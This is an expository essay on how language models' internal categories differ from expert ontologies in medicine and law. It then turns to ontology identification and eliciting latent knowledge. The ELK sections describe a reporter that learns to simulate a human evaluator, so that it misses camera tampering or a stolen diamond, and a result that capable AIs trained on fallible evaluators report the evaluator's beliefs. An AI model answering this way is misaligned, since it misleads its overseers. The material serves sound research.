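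Merger agreements provide a legal example of a finer category. These contracts state when a company's board may withdraw its support for a deal, such as when continuing would "more likely than not" breach the directors' duties. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *On Measuring Semantic Preservation in Legal Ontology Learning*, had six models answer 2,346 multiple-choice questions about such contracts. Each model answered once from the text and once from an ontology it had generated from that text. The ontologies tended to replace the different standards with one concept, such as "LikelyViolationOfFiduciaryDuties". Using the ontology instead of the text lowered performance by an average of 65% on questions about the standard for accepting a better offer, and by 1% on a simple yes-or-no question. Lawyers didn't write these ontologies, so the study shows only that models can use distinctions that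 an explicit ontology has merged.

Activations come in degrees, so a model has no "category" until someone chooses a cut-off, and that choice can change the kind of mismatch. A typical single-feature readout for a legal factor can catch 90% of the passages with the factor (coverage 0.9), but about three in four of the passages it flags are then false alarms (purity 0.24). The feature therefore seems coarser than the factor. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a stricter cut-off that flags only 0.1% of the passages without the factor would produce about 40 hits and 4 false alarms. Coverage would then be 0.3 and purity 0.9, so the same feature would seem finer than the factor. Anyone who reports that a model is coarser or finer than an ontology should therefore give both coverage and purity at several cut-offs.

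Computer scientists met similar problems when they tried to connect databases. In *An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches*, Visser, Jones and colleagues (1997) call the cross-cutting kind a "categorisation mismatch". Two systems share a class but divide it differently, as when one divides animals into mammals and birds and the other into carnivores and herbivores. Their "aggregation-level mismatch", in which two systems define classes at different levels of abstraction, includes both coarser and finer categories. A missing category has no direct counterpart in their scheme, because they don't count two definitions with nothing in common as a mismatch.

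Visser and colleagues wanted to know which mismatches make it difficult to translate between ontologies. Cardiff University's ontology of student records had one term, "passed", for completing a year. Liverpool's also had "deemed", for students treated as having passed even though they hadn't met all the requirements, for example because of illness. Translating Liverpool's records into Cardiff's terms is easy but loses some detail. Translating in the other direction requires information that Cardiff's records don't contain. Cross-cutting categories make translation difficult in both directions. If one ontology sorts animals by biological class and another by diet, knowing that an animal is a mammal doesn't tell you what it eats. Visser and colleagues tentatively rate this kind of mismatch as hard to resolve and very likely to occur.

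Two ontologies can also have all the same visible links and still describe different things. In one example, both ontologies list cormorants as birds and birds as animals, but the "cormorants" in one of them are bronze sculptures in Liverpool. Similarly, a model's categories could nest just as SNOMED CT's do even if its category for pneumonia contained every note with the word "pneumonia" in it, including notes that rule the disease out.

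### Four explanations and their tests

Human experts also build ontologies that don't match each other. Smart and Engelbrecht suggest several causes, including the task, the technique used to elicit the experts' knowledge, their expertise and their culture. For example, British Army plans specify objectives and the reasons for them, while US Army plans specify in detail how to achieve the objectives. The two armies' planning ontologies reflect this difference.

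For language models, four explanations cover most cases. Each predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument produced the mismatch. | The SAE, its size and seed, the layer or the type of readout | The mismatch disappears or takes another form. |
| The model follows patterns in text. | The wording without the facts, then the facts with as little change in wording as possible | The model's grouping follows the wording. |
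| The expert category serves another purpose. | The expert labels, with the same cases | The model agrees with labels made for a different purpose. |
| The model lacks the distinction. | The deciding fact, in matched pairs of cases | Neither the activations nor the answers change consistently. |

It makes sense to test the readout first, because a mismatch that disappears with a better readout needs no further explanation. For example, F14, the use of restricted materials, had the weakest single-feature readout in Qwen3-1.7B, with an AUC of 0.861. Zhang and Ashley raised the AUC to 0.970 with five features from the same layer and to at least 0.9998 with the full activations, so the poor match came from allowing only one feature.

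They also drew new samples of training passages for Qwen3-8B and selected the features again. For 22 of the 26 factors, the sets of five features overlapped enough to meet a threshold they had set in advance. F24 was one of the four exceptions, which is a reason for caution about the feature it shares with F27. But this check kept the same SAE.

For one check, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* trained a new SAE on II-Medical-8B and compared its chapter directions with those from the parent model's SAE. The average cosine was 0.835, and all 17 cosines were positive. This is good evidence that the broad directions don't depend on one dictionary, but it is only weak evidence about individual features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more thorough design, with two types of SAE and five seeds of each for every model. Its comparisons include probes on the full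 activations and on randomly chosen features.

Asking a model to write out its ontology doesn't avoid the problem, because what it writes depends on the prompt. In the merger study, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 27.4 percentage points of accuracy with one method of generating an ontology and 8.4 with another. The texts and the model were the same, so most of the larger loss must come from the method.

To test whether the model follows patterns in text, researchers could write two clinical notes. One would describe a heart attack through its symptoms and test results without naming it, and the other would say only that the patient's father died of a heart attack. If the model groups only the second note with heart attacks, its category depends on the wording. For law, Zhang and Ashley suggest using passages about access restrictions that have no legal significance. A readout that reacts to any mention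 of restrictions would misclassify these passages.

Some expert categories differ from the model's because they record something other than the illness. In ICD-10-CM, the same broken wrist gets one code during active treatment and another during routine healing. A model that represents only the injury would merge the two codes even if it represented broken wrists correctly. A model that groups strokes with epilepsy conflicts with ICD-10 but matches ICD-11. The best test would have doctors relabel the same hospital notes by illness, without regard to billing. If the model's groupings matched the doctors' labels wherever those differed from the codes, the codes' purpose would be a good explanation for the mismatch. Researchers should choose the alternative labels in advance, since almost any grouping will match some ontology if they try enough ontologies.

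Showing that the model lacks a distinction is hardest, because a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. Researchers need to show that the same method can find an equally subtle distinction that the model clearly makes in its answers. They can also examine the model's mistakes. When a model's summary of a case omits the confidentiality measures, Zhang and Ashley ask whether a readout can still find them in the model's activations. If it can, the model represented the measures but left them out of the summary.

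More than one explanation can be right for the same mismatch. For example, a model might not distinguish between the two codes for a broken wrist because the distinction serves billing and rarely appears in ordinary medical writing.

### When a disease category is wrong

By the mid-1970s, doctors could test for hepatitis A and B, and researchers found that many people who developed hepatitis after a blood transfusion had neither. They called the illness "non-A, non-B hepatitis". In 1989, a team led by Michael Houghton at the company Chiron identified the hepatitis C virus, which caused most of these cases. A different virus, now known as hepatitis E, caused the outbreaks of non-A, non-B hepatitis from contaminated water.

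The label "non-A, non-B hepatitis" described these patients accurately, and many researchers understood that it was a placeholder. It was wrong only as the name of a single disease, because it covered both hepatitis C and hepatitis E. Hepatitis C often becomes chronic and hepatitis E usually doesn't, so a doctor who expected the same course in both groups would have been wrong about many patients.

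The philosopher Richard Boyd's idea of a *homeostatic property cluster* helps to explain the error. This is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of the category needn't have every property. Many people with hepatitis C have no symptoms for years, for example, but the virus still connects their antibodies, their risk of liver damage and their response to antiviral drugs. The argument that a disease category can be wrong about the world then goes like this:

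1. Doctors use disease categories to make predictions, such as how an illness will develop or which drug will help.
2. These predictions carry over to new patients when the same mechanism is at work in them.
3. Which mechanism is at work doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the patient.
4. A category can therefore combine patients with different mechanisms, and predictions based on it will then fail for some of them.

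A model that splits a category experts treat as one may have detected a difference in mechanism. Suppose a model trained on hospital records from the 1980s had divided non-A, non-B hepatitis into transfusion cases and waterborne cases. The split would have been a useful clue, but the transfusion records would also have mentioned surgery, and the waterborne records would have mentioned contaminated wells. The model might have separated the circumstances of infection without detecting any difference between the diseases. Confirming the split required evidence from outside the records, in this case the viruses themselves.

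Mechanisms are often less clear than this. *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP* explains that symptoms can occur together because they share a cause or because they cause one another, as when worry leads to insomnia, insomnia to fatigue and fatigue to more worry. Boyd's account allows for either explanation, but we can't tell which is right from the pattern of symptoms, so we couldn't tell from a model that has learned only that pattern.

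Diagnosis is arguably a social practice too. The philosopher Peter Zachar argues that psychiatric disorders are *practical kinds*, categories that people choose because they are useful for some purpose, and that different purposes may justify different categories. The risks of high blood pressure rise steeply beyond certain levels, which helps to justify a diagnostic threshold. But in most areas of mental health, according to *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP*, impairment seems to increase steadily with symptoms, with no obvious place for a cut-off. The choice of cut-off then depends partly on available resources and on how much overdiagnosis people will accept. If a model required six symptoms for a diagnosis of depression instead of the DSM's five, the mismatch would not show that the DSM is wrong.

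Even some major revisions are decisions of this kind. Doctors already knew that strokes happen in the brain when the WHO reclassified them in ICD-11. The WHO did so because it chose to give more weight to where the damage occurs than to the blood vessels that cause it. The third premise also isn't always true in psychiatry, because a diagnosis can change the person who receives it, as the philosopher Ian Hacking argued.

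The objection shows that the argument applies only to some medical categories. It works for hepatitis because its conclusion is about causes, which exist whatever the committee decides. It doesn't work for a cut-off on a continuous scale or for the choice of ICD chapter. When a model splits a category more finely than the ICD does, there is little reason to think the split has exposed a mistake in the ICD unless it improves predictions about new patients.

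### When the category belongs to the law

In the spring of 1886, importers named Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies to New York. The tariff law of 1883 put a 10% duty on vegetables but let fruit in free. The customs collector, Edward Hedden, charged the duty, and the importers sued to get it back. They read dictionary definitions of "fruit" to the court and called two witnesses with 30 years in the trade, but both said that "fruit" and "vegetables" had no special meaning in the trade.

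The trial judge ruled for Hedden because people did not call tomatoes fruit in common speech, whatever their botanical classification (Counsel Stack, *Nix v. Hedden*). The importers appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). The justices accepted that tomatoes are botanically "the fruit of a vine," as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas (full opinion on FindLaw). But people ate them at dinner with the soup, fish or meat, and not as dessert, so the Court treated them as vegetables under the tariff.

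A model that grouped tomatoes with peaches would be botanically correct, but the importers would still owe the duty, because the decision depended on how people used the word "vegetable". A model's associations between words could be evidence of that usage. Patterns in text can mislead researchers who want to know whether a model understands disease, but they might be what a court needs to determine ordinary meaning. The law made ordinary meaning the standard, though, and Congress could have changed that standard by defining "fruit" botanically.

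The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross made a more radical claim about legal categories in his essay "Tû-Tû", first published in 1951. Brożek, in *On tû-tû* (2015), sets out the argument and criticises it. Ross imagines a tribe in which anyone who meets their mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû". Anyone who is tû-tû must go through a purification ceremony. His argument about what the word refers to has four steps:

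1. If "tû-tû" refers to the facts that trigger it, then "whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû" is true by definition and tells us nothing.
2. If it refers to the duty to be purified, then "whoever is tû-tû must be purified" tells us nothing.
3. If it refers to the duty in the first statement and the facts in the second, the two statements no longer connect, and we can't conclude that someone who eats the chief's food must be purified.
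4. So the word refers to nothing.

Ross thought the same was true of "ownership". Such words are still useful because they shorten the rules. Suppose people who are tû-tû are also unfit for combat and for hunting. The tribe then needs six rules if it uses the word, three for becoming tû-tû and three for what follows, but nine if it doesn't, one for each pairing of a cause with a consequence. With ten ways of becoming an owner and ten rights of owners, the law would need 20 rules with the word "ownership" and 100 without it.

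If Ross is right, a model with no category of ownership could answer every question under the existing rules correctly by storing only the 100 direct links. A missing legal category would then not reduce accuracy, whereas a model with no category for hepatitis C would probably make worse predictions about patients.

Brożek rejects the argument because it would show that almost any word refers to nothing. Suppose that lions and tigers are totem animals, and that the tribe must worship totem animals with sacrifices. The same four steps would then show that "totem animal" refers to nothing, although Ross treats the term as meaningful. Even "food" would refer to nothing if the tribe had a rule that people must share it. Logic alone therefore can't show that ownership is unreal while food is real, so Ross had to assume it. Assalin (2026), in *A Very Scandinavian Saga (Part IV)*, treats the essay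 as part of a longer change in Ross's views, which ended when he abandoned logical empiricism, a philosophy that ties meaning closely to what people can observe or prove.

Brożek also argues that, besides saving space, categories like ownership help people extend rules to new cases. Suppose someone in the tribe kills an animal that isn't a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. No rule covers this, but the elders can see that it resembles two ways of becoming tû-tû and may decide that purification is due. Lawmakers could similarly adapt the rules on owning land and goods to intellectual property instead of starting from nothing. CATO factors also link the facts of a case to its outcome. Researchers could test whether a model uses such categories by telling it that people have a new right in things they bought, because they own them, and then asking whether the right covers things they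 inherited. A model that used a category of ownership should extend the right to inherited things, while one that relied only on the old links between facts and outcomes would have no basis for doing so.

Whether or not ownership refers to something, the difference between law and medicine needs only weaker premises:

1. Legal rules determine which facts bring a case under a category and what follows from that.
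2. Legislatures and courts have the authority to make, interpret and change those rules.
3. A model has no such authority.
4. A finer split in a model therefore changes neither what the category covers nor what follows from it.

The split might still matter, because lawyers often argue that an earlier decision shouldn't apply to a new case that differs in some important way, and a model could suggest such a difference. If a court accepts the argument, the law may then draw a finer distinction. Courts also make mistakes about the law, but another institution, such as a higher court, has to correct them.

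One objection is that many legal categories depend on past facts that a court's ruling doesn't change. F21 applies if the defendant knew that the information was confidential, and F26 applies if the defendant obtained it through deception. A court can get these facts wrong, and a model that picked up a detail in the evidence could in principle get them right.

That exception is real, but it concerns how a rule applies, not what the rule is. Suppose a model separates defendants who were certain that the information was secret from those who only suspected it. The distinction may be real and may even predict how the defendants behaved, but whether suspicion is enough for F21 is still a question about the law. When a model's classification under F21 differs from a court's, researchers should therefore find out whether the difference is about what the defendant knew or how much knowledge the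 law requires. The model could show that the court was wrong only about what the defendant knew.

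## Ontology identification: translating a model's variables into human terms

*Ontology identification* is the problem of finding which parts of a model's representation of the world correspond to the things human words refer to. If a model gets a fact right that a court or a hospital coder got wrong, people can benefit only if they can find that fact among the model's variables. AI safety researchers raised the problem long before anyone looked for ICD chapters in a language model. They were mainly worried about goals, because an AI that is supposed to protect something has to locate that thing in its own representation of the world, which its designers may not have planned.

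### Looking for diamonds

The standard example, from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Even with a definition as precise as "carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms", the programmers may face two problems. They may be wrong about what the world is made of, as someone who knew about atoms but not protons would be. Or they may know what diamond is but not how the machine represents it. Medicine has had both problems. Doctors in 1980 didn't know about the hepatitis C virus, and knowing what a heart attack is doesn't tell doctors today where to find that concept in a model's activations.

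Arbital describes how badly this could go. Suppose the machine can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms, and it then sees evidence of nuclear physics. It would conclude that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms that contains a gigantic computer simulating nuclear physics, and it would try to make diamond outside the simulation. We might have expected it to decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and carry on.

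Applying an old goal to a new description of the world can also require a judgment about what matters. Someone who wants to make diamonds and then learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon for that purpose.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to do the translation. An agent has an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. Let $O_0$ be the old set of possible states, $O_1$ the new set, and $U$ a function that scores the old states. If $\varphi$ translates new states into old ones, the agent can score a new state $s$ by translating it first:

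$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\varphi(s)), \qquad \varphi: O_1 \to O_0$$

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. De Blanc's program looked for the translation that lets each model imitate the other most closely. Translating a position into the old model, predicting where a move leads and translating back should give nearly the same result as making the prediction in the new model. The best translation matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the center of the five positions about equally between the two middle positions of the four. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

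The ends were easy to match because the agent could see when it had reached one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. For a clinical model, $\varphi$ would have to turn thousands of numbers into a statement like "this patient has had a heart attack", usually without such a clear observation to match them to.

### Two reporters with the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the most detailed account of why this translation is hard. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* takes camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere,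 even though nobody watching would notice it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such facts.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a network of variables, each depending on some of the others. People also reason with a network, with variables such as "the diamond is in the room", while the predictor's variables might record the voltage on a wire or what occupies each point in space. To connect the two networks, developers train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's variables and answers questions in human terms. Its training examples come from situations that people understand well enough to label.

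Developers want a *direct translator*, which computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. It might find the point in space that holds the diamond and check whether that point is inside the vault. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person who saw the footage and the plan would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Label |
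|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera image | No | Yes | None, or a mistaken "yes" |

The training data contain only situations like the first two rows, where both reporters are always right, so training doesn't favor the translator. If situations like the third row were added and people labelled them from the footage, training would favor the simulator, because only the simulator would reproduce their mistakes.

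Better labels help only up to a point. For example, the person who planned a theft could label it, using knowledge that other viewers lack. A reporter trained on such labels could still learn to simulate a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would then miss tampering based on physics that no person understands.

Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to make training favour the translator. Penalising complexity could help, because a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning and a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. This may stop working for larger predictors, because the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. They also consider penalising reporters that rely on the predicted footage. This could fail if a thief fakes the camera image first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out.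 Once the image is faked, people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to answer "safe" at that point.

### Reading the illness or reading the coder

A linear probe is a very simple reporter. If its labels are ICD codes, it might learn to read whether the patient had a heart attack, as far as the model can tell. It might also learn to read whether a coder would record one. Here is an invented set of 100 hospital notes in which the two agree 95 times:

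| | Coder recorded a heart attack | Coder recorded something else |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had a heart attack | 47 | 3 |
| Patient did not | 2 | 48 |

In the three missed cases, the test results clearly show a heart attack, but the doctor wrote only "chest pain", and coders aren't allowed to diagnose from test results. In the two extra cases, the doctor wrote "probable heart attack" at discharge. Under American rules, coders must record a hospital inpatient's "probable" diagnosis as if the doctor had confirmed it. The scan described in each of these two notes fits an inflamed heart muscle better than a heart attack.

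A readout that was right about every patient would match 95 of the 100 codes. As a yes-or-no score, its AUC against the codes would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{47}{49} + \tfrac{48}{51}\right) \approx 0.95.$$

A readout that predicted the coder's labels perfectly would have an AUC of 1. Training on those labels would favour it, and so would choosing the probe with the higher AUC. Removing the five disputed notes doesn't solve the problem, because both readouts then get all 95 remaining notes right.

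A readout of the coder can do better than a readout of the illness only because the coder's departures from the illness follow rules. If the five departures had been typing errors, nothing in the notes would predict them.

The same ambiguity affects the chapter probes, which were trained on billing codes. When a probe disagreed with a code, it may have been wrong about the patient, or it may have been right and the code reflected something else. We can't tell from the AUC alone how often each happened.

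A readout of the coder and a readout of the illness can be told apart only on notes where the code and the illness differ, and a random test set may not contain any. If 5% of notes are like this, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none, so researchers would do better to look for such notes or write them. They could take a note with clear test results and change the doctor's words from "heart attack" to "chest pain, cause unclear". A readout of the coder should then switch its answer, while a readout of the illness should change only a little, since the doctor's opinion is only part of the evidence. Researchers could then keep the doctor's words and change the test results.

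Having doctors relabel the notes would remove the influence of coding rules, but a probe trained on the new labels might learn to predict what a doctor would conclude rather than whether the patient has the illness. In some cases, later evidence such as a repeat scan or an autopsy could show where the two differ. Cases that every doctor reading the note would get wrong are the hardest to label, and they are also where information from the model would be most valuable.

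A linear probe could act as a human simulator even though it is too simple to work through a doctor's reasoning. Language models are trained to predict what people write, so by the end of a list of test results, the model may already have computed that the doctor is about to write "heart attack". A probe could read that prediction directly, so the human simulator might need no more computation than the direct translator.

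### When translation is guaranteed

The optimistic view, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that models and people will tend to arrive at the same categories because some ways of summarising the world are much better than others for almost any purpose. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as fairly simple summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction. If the hypothesis holds for heart attacks, a capable model should have a variable for them, and a translator would only have to find it.

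Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this claim for two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains those parts with hidden variables of its own. Call the model's hidden variable $M$ and the human category $H$. Translation is guaranteed under two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once we know $M$, learning about $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
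- *Redundancy:* we can work out $H$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Mediation requires $M$ to contain all the information that the two parts share, and redundancy makes $H$ part of that information. So $M$ determines $H$, whatever else $M$ contains.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at a steady temperature. We can work out the temperature from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one portion by observing another far away. An alien physicist who could fully explain how the portions are related would therefore have a variable, or a combination of variables, that determines the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If a category explains how two parts of a system are related but can't be worked out from each part separately, another agent could explain the same relation with variables that don't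 determine the category.

The theorem still applies when the conditions hold only approximately, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If mediation is exact and $\varepsilon$ is the uncertainty about $H$ that remains after seeing either part, the uncertainty that remains after seeing $M$ is at most $2\varepsilon$. Suppose half the patients in a chest pain clinic have had a heart attack, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the two parts are tests that are each right 90% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.47 bits, and the theorem guarantees only that at most 0.94 of the original 1 bit remains. With tests that are right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.16 bits. The model may well do better than these limits.

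Many diagnoses are worse candidates than a heart attack. For example, no single symptom shows whether someone has major depression. Splitting a long interview into halves might help, since each half could contain most of the relevant information. Legal categories also often depend on combinations of facts. A document can show that information was secret without showing whether the defendant used deception to get it.

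The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is another weakness, because ELK matters most when the model predicts better than people do. The agents can disagree about other parts of the world, but the theorem guarantees nothing about categories that depend on those parts. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which variables. So a direct translator could exist even if training on human labels keeps producing the simulator.

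These objections apply to one mathematical version of the idea. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of this line of research, distinguishes the general hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from the proposal that such abstractions consist of redundant information. The general hypothesis could be true even if the proposal is wrong.

### Whether models converge with each other

The general hypothesis is partly empirical, and researchers have tested it mostly by comparing models with other models. According to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed in 2024, more capable models have increasingly similar representations, even when one learned from text and another from images. A common test gives captions to a language model and the matching pictures to a vision model, then counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both.

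Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with far more data in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With 1,024 pairs, the two models shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance. With 15 million pairs, they shared only 0.8%. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may just be another car, and both models find it. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of all items instead, so that the number of neighbours grew with the collection, agreement stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure.

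Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate measures of similarity between models. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance. Wider models also tend to score higher by chance on many measures. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how high the scores still got. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match.

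The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the maximum over layers can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider convergence in overall structure an open question. They also point out that ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. On either account, the evidence is better for agreement on broad groups than on detail.

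*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures overall structure without using exact distances. The method connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then identifies the links that two models share. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the method mostly repeats the neighbour test and adds little evidence about overall structure.

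None of this shows that models converge on *human* categories, since two models could match each other and both differ from the ICD. Still, in some of the medical results, agreement was also better on broad groups than on detail.

### Models that learned from the experts

The medical and legal studies compare models with expert categories directly, but they don't fill this gap. The hypothesis is that different minds reach the same categories *independently*, and language models have almost certainly read textbooks, guidelines and judgments written in the experts' terms. A model may place heart attacks near angina because both involve a poor blood supply to the heart, or because cardiology textbooks discuss them together. A match with the ICD is therefore much weaker evidence for natural abstractions than the same match would be in a model that had never seen medical writing.

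Models trained on patient records, such as the GloVe vectors that partly matched the ontology, are a little more independent. But experts had already defined the conditions in those records, so the model only had to arrange them. A stronger test would be to train a model on raw heart tracings, blood results and scans, with no diagnoses, and check whether its variables separate heart attacks from inflamed heart muscle.

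Training on experts' writing helps ELK in one way and makes it harder in another. It makes a direct translator more likely to exist, because predicting medical text well probably requires variables close to the ones doctors use. But it also trains the model to predict what doctors will write, including their mistakes, which is the ability a human simulator needs. High readability is consistent with either a direct translator or a human simulator.

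In law, imitation is sometimes what we want. If the question is how a court would classify a contract, a good prediction of the court's decision is a good answer. But whether a defendant knew that information was confidential is a question about the past. A model might infer from the defendant's emails that they knew, and also predict that the judge will find otherwise. Christiano and colleagues limit their version of ELK to questions like this one, which have a clear answer that doesn't depend on what anyone decides.

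### Extending a concept one safe step at a time

Suppose an automatic method for ontology identification is trained only on an "easy set" of cases that people can label without error. We might reasonably ask for two guarantees. The method should never output "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may sometimes wrongly output "no". It should also correctly output "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set, since otherwise people could do without it.

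The argument debated in *implications of automated ontology identification* is that these modest guarantees lead to something implausible:

1. Any new "yes" outside the easy set must be correct, because the method never says "yes" wrongly.
2. We can therefore add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again.
3. If we can always find a predictor with suitable variables, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.
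4. Some of those cases will be so unfamiliar that extending the concept to them depends on what people value.
5. The original labels contained no information about values, so it is unclear how the method could get these cases right.

In an example of the fourth step, a hypothetical surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to its molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A diamond mirrored the same way would still be a diamond. To identify that mirroring matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond in the vault", the method would need information about why we care about each.

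Critics reply that the method could be useful without answering every question, including the one about the mirrored dog. Many cases would be clear if people could see what happened, such as a heart attack that a doctor missed. Defenders answer that the method would still have to distinguish clear cases from unclear ones, and that this also depends on people's values. The critics seem to be right if we want help only with missed heart attacks, but their reply doesn't seem to support a guarantee covering every possible case.

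*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives another reply, that the repeated steps aren't needed. We can imagine two situations with the same easy set and labels but different correct answers for some further case. A method that must never return a false "yes" has to return "no" for that case in both situations.

In 2000, European and American heart specialists redefined the heart attack around sensitive blood tests, such as those for troponin, so that much smaller amounts of damage counted. If a set of older notes contained only large heart attacks and healthy hearts, both definitions would label every note the same way. No method could then work out from those labels whether a tiny amount of damage counts as a heart attack.

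The argument does not prove impossibility, because nobody has shown that the process would go on to cover every case, and the step about values is informal.

### What the 2026 impossibility result proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, do have a proof, though of a different claim. They represent the world as a diagram of variables that cause one another, with the AI's answers and its reward included. An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it is the AI's own best guess. If $Y$ is the variable in question and $o$ is what the AI observes, answering $y$ is honest when

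$$P_{\text{AI}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_{\text{AI}}(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every other value } y'.$$

They first show that a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to get honest ones. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which answers are true. That evaluator might be a doctor, a coder or a piece of software. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about what follows:

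- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will say what the evaluator believes instead of what it believes itself.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training *may* still produce an AI that says what the evaluator would believe. This holds for any training method that doesn't favour some fully capable AIs over others.

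The 100 hospital notes illustrate both. If the training data includes all of them, the model earns the most reward by predicting the coder, because the five codes that differ from the illness follow rules the model can learn. Without those five notes, honestly reporting the illness earns the same reward as imitating the coder, so the labels don't determine which one the model learns.

"Fully capable" is a demanding condition because it means choosing the best possible answers however the situation changes. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that the AI's answers affect only its reward, which would be false if a hospital used them to decide how to treat patients.

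The result about a perfect evaluator shows that rewarding answers can't guarantee honesty unless something else about the training favours it, such as a preference for simpler solutions or a check on the model's internal variables. It doesn't show that training will produce an imitator, or that honest AI is impossible. Probes are one way to check internal variables, but a probe trained on codes gets its labels from the same coder. The probe has access to more information because it looks inside the model, but its labels still don't determine which variable we meant.

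Both results also exclude ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. In their setting, "heart attack" is already a variable in the model, and the only doubt is whether the AI will report its value honestly. If a model has no such variable, or has one that only partly overlaps with the doctors' category, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues raise this problem and leave it for future work.

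## Eliciting knowledge that human categories do not capture

A model that answers truthfully in human terms may still leave out much of the information it has learned. How much this matters depends on how its categories differ from the human ones. If each of its categories falls within a single human category, a truthful answer may only be less detailed than it could be. But if its categories each overlap several human ones, a truthful answer can leave a doctor with a worse idea of a patient's risk than no answer would.

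### What a truthful answer leaves out

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients with serious infections into four states, according to how their blood pressure and laboratory results are changing. The hospital's code book has only two categories, which record severity in one version and the site of the infection in another. All the numbers are invented.

| Model's state | Patients | Death rate | Severity code | Site code: urinary | Site code: lung |
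|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 2% | No sepsis | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 250 | 6% | No sepsis | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 250 | 30% | Sepsis | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 250 | 40% | Sepsis | 50 | 200 |

We assume that a patient's risk of death depends only on the state. Each of the four states falls under only one severity code, so the model can always give the right code. The average death rate is 4% without sepsis and 35% with it. A doctor who hears only "sepsis" will therefore expect a 35% risk for patients whose real risk is 30% or 40%.

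To measure the loss, let $r$ be a patient's risk given the state and $C$ the code. The share of the variation in risk that the code preserves is

$$\frac{\text{Var}\big(E[r \mid C]\big)}{\text{Var}(r)} \approx \frac{0.0240}{0.0255} \approx 0.94.$$

Losing 6% may not matter for most decisions, but it would matter to a hospital with 250 intensive care beds and 500 sepsis patients, because it couldn't tell from the codes which half to admit first. Splitting the sepsis code in two would solve that problem.

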